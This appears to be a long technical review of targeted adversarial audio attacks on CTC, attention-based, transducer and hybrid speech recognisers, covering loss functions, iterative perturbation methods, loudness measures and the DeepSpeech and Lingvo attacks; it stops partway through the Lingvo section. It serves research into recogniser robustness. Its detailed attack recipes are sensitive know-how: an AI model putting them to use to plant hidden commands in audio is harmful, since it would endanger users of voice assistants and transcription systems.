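# How hard CTC, attention-based, transducer and hybrid speech recognisers are to attack

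## How four kinds of speech recogniser work and what a targeted attack is

Automatic speech recognisers convert recorded speech into text for dictation software, voice assistants, live captions and meeting transcripts. A recogniser takes a waveform, a list of numbers tracking air pressure, and returns a sentence. Neural networks now do most or all of this work. Someone who knows a network's weights can calculate a small change to its input that produces a chosen wrong output, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In speech recognition, it is a recording that people hear as one sentence and the recogniser transcribes as another, as Carlini and Wagner demonstrated in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018).

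Speech recognisers come in four main designs. The oldest still in use is the hybrid, in which a neural network scores speech sounds and a separate graph, built from a dictionary and a model of likely word sequences, finds the words. The other three are "end-to-end" designs, meaning that one network turns sound into text. They are the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model, the attention-based encoder-decoder (or attention model) and the transducer. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes end-to-end models as the prominent approach, but *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) noted that industry had widely adopted hybrids, partly because they need comparatively little training material. No single end-to-end design has displaced the others. The public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025)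 listed 86 models on 27 March 2026, including CTC, transducer and attention models. The fastest entry on 4 September 2026 was a CTC model, according to *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026). Many newer systems produce text with a large language model, which emits one symbol after another, as an attention model does, and the same formula describes its output.

### From sound to encoder vectors

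Suppose a speaker takes three tenths of a second to say "no". At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, the recording is a list of 4,800 numbers.

A recogniser first turns the waveform into features for the network, in a set of steps called the front end. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, used a typical front end, which slides a 25-millisecond window over the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands at each step. This turns the 4,800 samples into 28 frames of 80 numbers. The hybrid recogniser that Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* has a similar front end, which cuts the waveform into overlapping windows, applies a Fourier transform to get the frequencies,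 keeps the magnitudes and takes their logarithm. Each of those steps has a derivative, so an attacker can work out how a small change to any of the 4,800 samples changes the features.

The features then go to the encoder, the part of the network that turns them into a sequence of internal vectors, usually a shorter one. The encoder in Chan, Jaitly and colleagues' *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) shortens the sequence eightfold, which would leave three or four vectors for a spoken "no". This example uses three, called h₁, h₂ and h₃. From here on, a "frame" is one of these encoder steps. The transcript has two letters, and nobody has marked which frame goes with which letter. Prabhavalkar and colleagues classify end-to-end designs by how they handle this missing alignment.

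### CTC models

A CTC model adds very little to the encoder. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a family of recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, the CTC version adds a single linear layer. For each frame, this layer gives a probability to every letter and to one extra symbol, the blank, written ∅ here. An alignment picks one symbol per frame. Merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into text. The blank lets the model output nothing between letters and keeps double letters apart, since "hello" would become "helo" without a blank between the two l's.

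Over three frames, exactly five alignments collapse to "no": nno, noo, n∅o, no∅ and ∅no. The probability of the text is the sum of their probabilities, and the probability of each alignment is a product over frames:

P(text | audio) = Σ (over alignments A) Π (over frames t) P(aₜ | hₜ)

Suppose the model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
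|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ∅ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Then nno and noo each have probability 0.126, n∅o has 0.168, no∅ has 0.036 and ∅no has 0.063. The total for "no" is 0.519. Listing every alignment soon becomes infeasible. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, counts almost 10⁴⁰ of them for 50 letters over 100 frames. A dynamic programming method gets the same sum with much less computation by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame.

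Each factor in the product depends only on the audio, so the probability of o in frame 3 is the same whether frame 1 came out as n or as blank. Hannun gives the example of a recording of "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is A, the next should almost certainly be A too, and if the first is t, the next should be r. A CTC model cannot represent this dependence because it assumes that the outputs are independent of one another given the audio.

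### Attention models

Attention models drop this assumption. After the encoder comes a decoder, the part of the model that turns the encoder's vectors into text symbols, and it emits them one at a time. Each new symbol depends on the audio and on all the symbols before it. For the spoken "no":

P("no" | audio) = P(n | audio) × P(o | n, audio) × P(end | no, audio)

Before emitting each symbol, the model scores how well every encoder vector matches the decoder's current state, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the vectors with those weights. When the model emits n, the weights might be 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so most of the information comes from h₁. These weights take the place of an alignment between the symbols and the recording. Chan and colleagues found that the weights usually moved from left to right through the recording, but the model learned this from data,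 and its design does not enforce it.

The last factor in the product is the probability of the end symbol. A CTC model stops when the frames run out, but an attention model has access to the whole recording at every step and does not step through the frames one by one, so it needs a symbol to mark the end. Without one, "no" might be the whole transcript or the beginning of "nobody". An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to make every letter likely and also make the end symbol likely at the right place.

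The model uses earlier letters to predict the next one. It receives the correct earlier letters during training but its own guesses in ordinary use, so a mistake early in the sentence can spoil what follows. When Chan and colleagues substituted the model's own guesses one time in ten during training, its word error rate on clean voice searches fell from 16.2% to 14.1%.

### Transducers

*Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) proposed the transducer as an extension of CTC. The transducer keeps the blank and still moves through the frames strictly in order, but it adds a second network, the prediction network, which summarises the symbols emitted so far. At each step the model combines this summary with the current encoder vector and assigns a probability to every symbol and to the blank.

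A transducer can be pictured as moving through a grid whose columns are frames and whose rows count the letters emitted so far. It starts at the bottom left, moves up one row when it emits a letter, and moves right to the next frame when it emits a blank. A final blank at the top right ends the path. For "no" over three frames there are six paths: no∅∅∅, n∅o∅∅, n∅∅o∅, ∅no∅∅, ∅n∅o∅ and ∅∅no∅. The blank here means "go on to the next frame", whereas in a CTC model it means the current frame adds no letter. A transducer can therefore emit several letters in one frame and needs no blank between double letters.

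The probability of the text is again a sum over paths, and Graves computes it by filling in the grid. Write α(t, u) for the probability of reaching frame t with u symbols emitted. There are only two ways to get there, from the left by a blank or from below by the next letter:

α(t, u) = α(t−1, u) × P(blank at t−1, u) + α(t, u−1) × P(next letter at t, u−1)

The total is the value at the top right corner multiplied by the probability of the final blank. A transducer combines features of the other two end-to-end designs. It must pass through every frame in order, like a CTC model, and its next symbol depends on the text so far, as in an attention model. That symbol does not depend on the frames at which the earlier symbols came out.

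### Hybrid recognisers

A hybrid recogniser represents speech as a hidden Markov model (HMM), a chain of states that each stand for part of a speech sound in the context of its neighbouring sounds. For each frame of features, the network scores every state instead of producing letters. When someone says "no", the states for the n sound should score highly in the early frames, and the states for the vowel in the later ones.

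A decoding graph then links the sounds to words. Schönherr and colleagues, who used the open-source toolkit Kaldi, describe it as smaller graphs joined together: one for the grammar, one for the dictionary, one for how sounds vary with context, and one for the movement between states. The recogniser searches the graph for the path that best fits the state scores and reads the words off that path. A slowly spoken "no" stays longer in the same states but still gives the same word. A string of sounds that matches nothing in the dictionary has no path, however well the network scores it.

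Hannun shows that hybrid and CTC models are more closely related than they appear. An HMM reduces to essentially the CTC formula, with the blank as one more state, if all moves between permitted states are equally likely, no state is more common than another, and each state's score depends on the whole recording. Much of the practical difference therefore lies in the units, which are sounds in hybrids and letters in CTC models, and in the graph that comes after the network.

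### How the recogniser settles on a transcript

All four designs produce probabilities, and a separate decoding search picks one transcript from them. Greedy search takes the most likely symbol at each step. In the CTC example, it picks n, blank and o, and collapses them to "no". It is fast, but in a CTC model it can miss the most likely text, because it finds the single most likely alignment, while a text's probability is the sum over all its alignments. In Hannun's example, the alignment bbb is more likely than either aaa or aa∅, but those two both collapse to "a" and together make it more likely than "b".

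Beam search keeps several partial transcripts at once, extends each at every step, and discards all but the best few. Chan and colleagues found steady gains up to a beam of 16 candidates and no significant benefit beyond that. Hybrids use graph search, which follows the best paths through the decoding graph.

The search can also use a language model, which is trained on text and estimates how likely a sequence of words is without using the audio. The benefit is clearest for CTC models, which learn little about which symbols follow which. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of recognisers used to judge speech enhancement, describes them as prone to linguistic mistakes and often in need of an external language model. Other designs benefit too. Rescoring candidates with a language model cut the word error rate of Chan and colleagues' attention model from 14.1% to 10.3%. In a hybrid, the language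 model is already part of the graph.

### The attack

In a targeted white-box attack, the attacker starts with a recording x, a target sentence y of their choice, and complete knowledge of the recogniser. They look for the quietest sound δ that makes the recogniser transcribe x + δ as y. Causing any error at all in the transcript is much easier but usually less useful. Carlini and Wagner point out that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker.

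Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, write the general problem as

minimise loss(f(x + δ), y) + α‖δ‖, subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here f is the recogniser, and the loss is higher when the model assigns the target a lower probability. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the added sound, very often by the magnitude of its largest sample. The weight α sets the penalty on size, and some versions set it to zero. The size cannot exceed the bound ε.

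The attack solves this problem with the method used to train neural networks, but it adjusts the recording instead of the network's weights. It starts with δ at zero, runs the recogniser on x + δ and computes the loss on the target. It then traces the loss back through the network and the front end to find whether raising or lowering each sample would make the target more likely. It moves every sample slightly in that direction, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats, often for thousands of rounds. To keep the added sound quiet, Carlini and Wagner lower ε each time the attack succeeds, until they can find no further solution. The version in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) instead adjusts the weight given to the size of δ.

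Only the loss has to change from one design to the next. Lu and colleagues list the losses for the three end-to-end designs, and Schönherr and colleagues use cross-entropy on the states for the hybrid. Cross-entropy here is the sum, over the steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the desired answer.

| Design | Name of the loss | For the target "no" over three frames |
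|---|---|---|
| CTC model | CTC loss | −log of the summed probability of the five alignments |
| Attention model | Cross-entropy on the target text | −log P(n) − log P(o after n) − log P(end after "no") |
| Transducer | Transducer loss | −log of the summed probability of the six paths |
| Hybrid recogniser | Cross-entropy on HMM states | −log of the score of one chosen state, added up over the frames |

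The loss for the hybrid needs a desired state for every frame, so the attacker must supply these as well as a sentence. Schönherr and colleagues get the states by forced alignment, a standard procedure that takes a text and a recording and finds the sequence of states for that text that best fits the recording. When no alignment fits, they divide the frames equally among the states. The CTC and transducer losses don't specify when each part of the text occurs, so the attack can determine the timing as it runs.

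None of these losses exactly measures whether an attack has succeeded. In the CTC example, the loss on "no" is −ln 0.519, or about 0.66, when greedy search already returns "no". An attack that keeps lowering the loss from there adds more sound than it needs to reach the target. Carlini and Wagner state formally that a CTC loss of zero guarantees the target transcript but isn't necessary for it. An attack can also bring the loss fairly low and still fail, because the search prefers some other transcript or because one letter out of forty is wrong.

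An attacker can also look for a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on any recording. To find it, the attacker minimises the total loss over a large set of recordings, with the sound either mixed into the speech or placed before it. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) explain in *GhostPrefix* that this is attractive because an attacker can use such a sound against a live talker without knowing what that person is about to say.

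### Measuring success and loudness

The success rate is the share of attacked recordings whose transcript exactly matches the target. Carlini and Wagner count a single misspelling as a failure. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) instead reports the share of target commands for which at least one recording works, which is more lenient.

The word error rate (WER), which gives partial credit for a partly correct transcript, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference sentence. Recognition research uses the true sentence as the reference. Target WER uses the attacker's sentence, so a lower figure means a stronger attack and 0% is a complete success. If the target is "open the front door" and the recogniser returns "open front door now", one deletion and one insertion over four words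 give a target WER of 50%. Insertions can raise WER above 100%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds of WER, because an attack can ruin the true transcript without producing anything close to the target.

The same target WER can accompany very different success rates. Suppose there are ten target sentences of ten words each. If nine attacks succeed and the tenth gets every word wrong, the success rate is 90% and the target WER is 10%. If each attack gets one word wrong, the target WER is still 10%, but the success rate is zero.

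For loudness there are two common measures, and their signs run in opposite directions. Peak-level distortion compares the largest sample of the added sound with the largest sample of the recording:

distortion in dB = 20 log₁₀(max |δ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x|)

The result is normally negative, and a more negative number means a quieter sound. At −20 dB the added sound peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB at a hundredth. A positive number means that the added sound peaks higher than the speech. The energy signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares total energies, with the recording on top:

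SNR in dB = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

Here a higher number means quieter noise. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) treats noise at 20 dB as not disturbing comprehension and noise at 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible.

Flipping the sign of the peak-level distortion does not give the SNR, because speech has peaks far above its average level. Suppose the peaks are ten times the average (root-mean-square) level, and the added sound is a steady hiss at a hundredth of the peak. The peak-level distortion is −40 dB, but the SNR is only 20 dB. If the same energy is packed into a burst that lasts a hundredth of the recording, the SNR is still 20 dB, but the peak-level distortion rises to −20 dB. The literature sometimes confuses the two measures. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* cites Carlini and Wagner's figures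 as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB, although they measured peaks.

Papers on hybrids also use other measures. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a defence for hybrids, uses segmental SNR, which takes the ratio over short stretches of audio. Again, a higher value means a less conspicuous sound. Schönherr and colleagues argue that no such ratio captures what people hear, because loud speech hides noise at nearby frequencies. They instead measure how far the added sound rises above the threshold of hearing. An attack that hides its noise well may be very hard to notice even if its SNR is unremarkable.

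### Why might one design be harder to attack than another?

Each of the four designs has a loss that an attacker can reduce by gradient descent, so the formulas don't rule out an attack on any of them. But an attack may need a louder sound or fail more often on one design than on another, for at least three possible reasons.

Dependence between output symbols could make a recogniser easier or harder to attack. A CTC model treats each frame separately, so the attacker has to change the output more or less frame by frame. In an attention model or a transducer, forcing the first few symbols changes the probabilities of all later ones, which might make the rest of the target sentence easier to produce. But if the model has learned which words tend to follow which, an unlikely sentence might be harder to produce.

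Alignment may also affect how hard a model is to attack. CTC models and transducers have to account for every frame. To get the transcript "no" from a ten-second recording, the attacker must make the model produce those two letters, and no letters for all the frames in which the speaker is saying something else. An attention model can put its weight on one short stretch and then emit the end symbol. This flexibility may cause errors even without an attack. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite work in which attention models did very poorly on long or noisy recordings because their alignments were too flexible, while CTC models did much better.

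Gradients pass through the front end and the network, but beam search and graph search make discrete choices, and the ordinary attack does not differentiate through them. It improves the network's scores for the target transcript and relies on the search to select it. The more processing follows the network, including the beam, dictionary and language model, the more easily the attack can reach a low loss and still produce a transcript other than the target.

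The design may also matter little. Prabhavalkar and colleagues observe that most of an end-to-end model's power is in the encoder, and that a simple lookup table can replace a transducer's large decoder. *Omnilingual ASR* offers the same kind of encoder with either a CTC layer or an attention decoder on top. If the weakness is in the encoder, the two versions should share most of it.

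## DeepSpeech: attacking a CTC recogniser

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source CTC recogniser that Mozilla had built from a design by Baidu, and made it output every sentence they tried. Until then, forcing a chosen sentence on a speech recogniser had seemed much harder than forcing a chosen label on an image model. Much of the later work on other designs starts from their attack.

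### The earlier failure

The pessimism came largely from *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017). People judge a recogniser by its word error rate, which counts whole words and so has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore work on the training loss, but the CTC loss may not track the error rate closely. The paper proposes a substitute loss, also called Houdini, that multiplies the error count by a measure of how far the model scores its current answer above the alternatives.

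Houdini worked well against a CTC recogniser modelled on Baidu's DeepSpeech 2 when the goal was to cause errors of any kind. At the smallest perturbation that Cisse and colleagues tried, it produced a word error rate 2.3 times that of an attack using the CTC loss. Listeners could distinguish only 53.73% of the altered recordings from the originals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Making the recogniser output a chosen sentence was harder. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier", and the recogniser returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded quite different from the speech, the output was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues had forced chosen outputs from models that locate body joints or label the parts of a street scene, and concluded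 that speech seemed much more challenging.

Houdini's recogniser and DeepSpeech were both CTC models, so the design does not explain why one attack failed and the other succeeded. A cleverer loss does not explain it either, since Carlini and Wagner's first attack minimises the ordinary CTC loss that Houdini was meant to replace. The two teams attacked different networks under different settings, and neither paper isolates the cause. Carlini and Wagner credit strong iterative optimisation, which is the most plausible explanation.

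### From the letters back to the waveform

DeepSpeech works at 50 frames per second. An attacker has to trace the loss from its output back through the front end to the individual audio samples, and the front end was the difficult step. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) report in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* that an earlier attack framework for images and audio could not get past it, so the framework could produce altered spectrograms but not altered sound.

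Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the whole chain. A later version of their code does this by recomputing DeepSpeech's features inside TensorFlow, the software library that runs the network, so that the library can calculate the derivatives. The steps are much like those of the front ends described earlier. Each window is 512 samples long, a new one starts every 320 samples, and a further cosine transform leaves 26 numbers per frame.

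Each audio sample affects many outputs because it falls into one or two windows, the network processes each frame together with nine neighbours on either side, and recurrent layers carry information along the recording. Carlini and Wagner therefore adjusted all the samples at once. Earlier work on hidden voice commands, which sound like noise to people, had built the audio one frame at a time.

### The shrinking bound

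Ideally the attacker would minimise the peak-level distortion directly, on condition that the transcript equals the target. Gradient descent cannot use that condition, because a transcript changes abruptly from one text to another. Carlini and Wagner put the CTC loss in its place. They also found that an optimiser working directly on the peak level tends to oscillate around a solution without settling, so they penalised the energy of the added sound and used the peak only as a limit:

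minimise ‖δ‖² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here t is the target, c sets how much weight reaching the target gets relative to keeping the perturbation quiet, and dBₓ(δ) is the peak-level distortion.

1. Set τ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Run Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, until the transcript matches the target exactly.
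3. Lower τ and continue from the sound already found.
4. Stop when no further solution appears, with a ceiling of 5,000 iterations, and keep the last success.

After each success, the later code multiplies the bound by 0.8, lowering it by about 1.9 dB. If the added sound already peaks below the bound, the code first lowers the bound to that peak. A factor closer to 1 would give quieter results but take longer.

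Generating one adversarial recording took about an hour on a single graphics card. Processing ten at once cut the time to a few minutes each.

### What the attack achieved

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and randomly chose ten incorrect target sentences for each, excluding only targets too long for the recording. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs, with a mean peak-level distortion of −31 dB. At that level, the added sound peaks at about 3% of the recording's peak, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

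The noise level varied widely around the mean, with a 95% interval from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from about 18% of the recording's peak down to about half a per cent. The 100% success rate therefore includes some recordings with plainly audible noise. In one sample on Carlini and Wagner's web page, people hear "without the dataset the article is useless", but DeepSpeech transcribed it as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

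Part of the spread comes from length. Each extra character in the target cost roughly 0.1 dB, while longer source recordings seemed easier to attack, though Carlini and Wagner could not establish how far the two effects cancel out. They also tried three variations on the task:

| Task | Mean peak-level distortion | Added peak as a share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
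| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Making the recogniser transcribe nothing took by far the least noise. Carlini and Wagner use this to explain why long recordings may be easier to attack. A long sentence already contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and leave a sequence close to the target. With a short sentence, the attacker has to create letters that aren't there. Music, which contains no speech to reuse, needed more noise and 20,000 iterations.

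The attack needed many small steps. A single large step along the gradient often fools an image model, but here it lowered the loss at first and then stopped helping well before the model produced the target transcript. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the non-linear front end and the many iterations of the recurrent network. One step was enough to cause arbitrary errors, which fits the Houdini result that causing a wrong transcript is much easier than producing a chosen one.

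Random noise too weak to disturb ordinary recognition could also make the quietest examples fail. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. None of the examples survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

### A loss that stops when a frame is won

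An attack that minimises the CTC loss adds more sound to the recording than it needs to. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already returns "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but lowering the loss also alters the audio to make the recogniser more confident in the A, B and C.

Carlini and Wagner's remedy has two stages. They first run the attack with the CTC loss and read off the alignment it has produced, meaning the most likely symbol in each frame. They then hold that alignment fixed and start again from the sound already found, with a loss that looks at each frame separately:

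margin loss = Σ (over frames i) cᵢ × max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

(The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction reversed, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.) Once the wanted symbol scores highest in a frame, that frame adds nothing to the loss, and further optimisation can reduce the noise instead. Each frame also has its own weight cᵢ, because some characters are harder to force than others, and a single weight large enough for the hardest would push the easy ones further than necessary.

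In the earlier three-frame example, greedy search already returned "no" while the CTC loss was still 0.66. If the alignment is fixed as n∅o, the margin loss is zero, so it does not make the attack add more sound.

On the same 100 recordings, the margin loss reduced the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB. The peak of the added sound fell by more than half.

### The same network with a different search

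Carlini and Wagner guarantee the quieter examples only under greedy search. Under beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly.

An invented example shows how an attack can succeed against greedy search but fail against beam search. Someone says "not", and the attacker wants it transcribed as "no". Suppose that over four frames the model gives n a probability of 1 in the first and o a probability of 1 in the second, and that in each of the last two it gives the blank 0.52 and t 0.48. Greedy search picks the blank in both and returns "no", so the margin loss is zero and the attack is finished. But "no" has a probability of only 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.27. The other three combinations all collapse to "not", for a total of about 0.73, so a beam search that adds up alignments returns "not". To make it return "no",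 the attacker has to push the probability of t well below 0.5, the point at which greedy search starts to pick the blank.

DeepSpeech's resistance, measured by how loud a perturbation must be to succeed, differs between greedy and beam search even though the network and its weights are the same. The 7 dB difference between the two results also combines two effects: the margin loss adds less unnecessary sound, and the target transcript is easier to produce under greedy search. Carlini and Wagner do not report how loud the margin-loss examples would have to be to work under beam search, so how much each effect contributes is unknown.

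The choice of decoder also matters for other figures on DeepSpeech. Taori and colleagues say that DeepSpeech typically uses a beam of 500 candidates, which makes its transcripts more robust. They nevertheless switched it to greedy search, citing Carlini and Wagner, for an attack without access to the model's gradients. The attack evolved the noise by trial and error and, once the transcript was close to the target, estimated gradients from repeated queries. It reached two-word targets 35% of the time, and the rate would probably have been lower with the usual beam. Popular accounts left out the greedy-search condition. For example, The Gradient's 2018 explainer, *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, said that the margin loss worked 100% of the time.

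### What belongs to CTC and what to this model

Some of these results follow from the CTC formula. Because the model gives an output for every frame, an attacker can see which frames don't yet produce the target output and put the noise there. The margin loss needs an explicit alignment between the target text and these frames. An attacker could write a similar margin for each letter that an attention model emits, but it would not be tied to a particular frame.

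The limit of 50 characters per second has the same origin, because a CTC model cannot emit more symbols than it has frames. At that rate the text fills every frame and only one alignment is possible, so Carlini and Wagner could use the margin loss without running the CTC attack first. The gap between greedy and beam search also takes a form specific to CTC, because it comes from choosing one alignment when the text's probability is a sum over many.

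CTC assumes that the outputs at different frames are independent given the audio. But an attacker changes the audio, and because the windows overlap and the layers are recurrent, a change meant for one frame also affects the outputs at neighbouring frames. The assumption therefore helps the attacker less than it would if each frame could be attacked separately.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), lists recurrence as one reason speech is harder to attack than images, because gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through many time steps. It also lists beam search as an obstacle. DeepSpeech was recurrent, but Carlini and Wagner still succeeded every time with the CTC loss, so recurrence made attacks on this model harder but did not prevent them.

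Carlini and Wagner measured these loudness figures on one trained network and tested no other recogniser. Their −31 dB figure would need to be compared with one for another recogniser under the same conditions to show whether CTC models are easy or hard to attack. Even a second network trained in the same way might respond differently. Abdullah and colleagues trained pairs of recognisers with the same architecture, data, settings and random seeds, and found that adversarial recordings made for one almost never worked on the other. An attacker with the second recogniser's weights could still compute a new recording for it, so the experiment shows how specific adversarial recordings are to the network they were made for, but gives little evidence of how hard the second recogniser would be to attack directly.

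In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) applied the same CTC-loss method to Wav2Vec2, a newer open-source CTC model, and added a penalty for sound above the threshold of hearing. Protopopov optimised each attack across more than 700 simulated rooms and raised the penalty only when the transcript was right in all of them. When played through a portable speaker and recorded on a laptop, the best version produced the exact target in four of ten attempts, though listeners still heard it as noise. The method therefore works on Wav2Vec2, but Protopopov gives no distortion in decibels, so the result doesn't show whether Wav2Vec2 is harder to attack than DeepSpeech.

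### DeepSpeech since then

Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* page describes DeepSpeech as discontinued, and the code has been read-only since 19 June 2025. In July 2021, Thiele (2021) had already written in the Mozilla forum thread *Getting error while working with API* that the project was no longer maintained, and suggested Coqui, a company with its own speech toolkit. Coqui has since stopped maintaining that toolkit too, noting a shift towards newer models such as Whisper, an attention model from OpenAI.

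In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Carlini and Wagner's method with the CTC loss to attack DeepSpeech, with recordings of 109 speakers and 16 target texts. They tested whether software could still recognise the speaker afterwards, and for long targets it often could not. Their sample counts also suggest a limit that Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate did not reveal. They evaluated 109 altered recordings for the target "yes" but only 47 for a 17-word sentence full of rare words. They do not explain the drop, which could be due to failed attacks or to recordings too short to hold the text.

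*IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for hiding private words in recordings. Its main target was "DeepSpeechV3", for which it cites a Baidu paper, not Mozilla's software. The attack also used the CTC loss, and on Common Voice it made the recogniser output the chosen replacement words 96.5% of the time. The energy SNR was only 1.8 dB because the method was also meant to hide the words from human listeners.

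## Lingvo: attacking an attention-based recogniser

In 2019 Qin and colleagues, again including Carlini, made an attention model transcribe 1,000 recordings as sentences they had chosen, with no failures. They call the recogniser Lingvo, but Lingvo is Google's software framework for building models that turn one sequence into another, and they attacked one model built with it. Shen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Lingvo*, describe the framework as serving translation and speech synthesis as well as recognition. According to the *speech recognition* page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks, Qin and colleagues supplied the model already trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks.

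The model follows the Listen, Attend and Spell design. Its encoder stacks convolutional and LSTM layers (LSTMs are a kind of recurrent network), and its decoder is another LSTM. On the 1,000 unmodified recordings, it had a word error rate of 4.47% and got 58.6% of the sentences entirely right.

### Feeding the target text to the decoder

Giving the decoder the correct earlier symbols during training is called teacher forcing. The attack does the same and uses the same loss, with the attacker's sentence in place of the correct one. Suppose someone says "yes" and the target is "no". The attack computes how likely n is as the first letter under the model. It then gives the decoder an n, whether or not the model would have produced one, and computes how likely o is. Finally, it gives the decoder "no" and computes how likely the end symbol is. The loss adds up the penalties for all three symbols,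 and each change to the audio is chosen to reduce that total, so the end of a sentence can start to improve while the beginning is still wrong.

Qin and colleagues say only that they use the model's standard cross-entropy loss. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) gives the formula for a related attack, which is meant to cause errors of any kind. In that formula too, each symbol's probability depends on the reference symbols before it.

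The attack on Lingvo needs no alignment, unlike the attack on a hybrid or Carlini and Wagner's quieter attack on DeepSpeech. The decoder computes its attention weights over the encoder vectors with smooth functions, so the gradient passes through both the weights and the vectors. A change to the audio can make a stretch of sound more like an n to the network, or it can shift the decoder's attention to a stretch that already resembles one.

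### When the decoder reads its own output

In ordinary use, the decoder receives its own previous output instead of the correct symbols, a mismatch with training known as exposure bias. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) attributes it to teacher forcing, under which a model is never exposed to its own errors during training. An attack that uses the same loss might have the same problem. It could make every later symbol nearly certain given the right beginning and still fail because the model starts with the wrong letter and continues from there.

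Here are two invented recordings of "yes", both altered to give "no":

| | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of n | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Probability of o after n | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the end after "no" | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "no" | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Loss | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Greedy search returns | "no" | "yes" |

Both recordings have the same loss. But in recording B, the letter y has the remaining 0.55 at the first step, so greedy search picks y and never reaches the steps where "no" was almost certain. This attack could still succeed with beam search, which keeps both n and y as candidates. If "yes" has a total probability of 0.41, beam search returns "no".

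The gap closes if the attack goes far enough. If the wanted symbol is the most likely one at every step when the target text is supplied, greedy search will output the whole target, because each correct symbol gives it the right text for the next. Plain beam search is also guaranteed to find the target once the whole text has a probability above one half, which means a loss below 0.69. No rival text can then overtake it at any step, unless a language model or a correction for length changes the scores. This condition is demanding for a long sentence, since the average probability per symbol must be above 99% over 80 symbols. But an attacker can keep adjusting one recording until no wrong symbol is left, whereas a developer has to worry about errors on speech that was not in the training data.

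### A small perturbation, then a hidden one

Qin and colleagues' attack has two stages. The first is close to the DeepSpeech attack but uses cross-entropy instead of the CTC loss. It runs for 1,000 steps and initially limits the added sound to a peak of 2,000, on the scale where 16-bit audio reaches 32,768. Every tenth step, it transcribes the recording normally and lowers the limit if the transcript equals the target.

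The second stage reshapes the noise found in the first so that louder sound at nearby frequencies hides it. The attack relies on this effect, called frequency masking, because noise with a low peak can still stand out at frequencies where the speech has little energy. Schönherr and colleagues had already used frequency masking against Kaldi.

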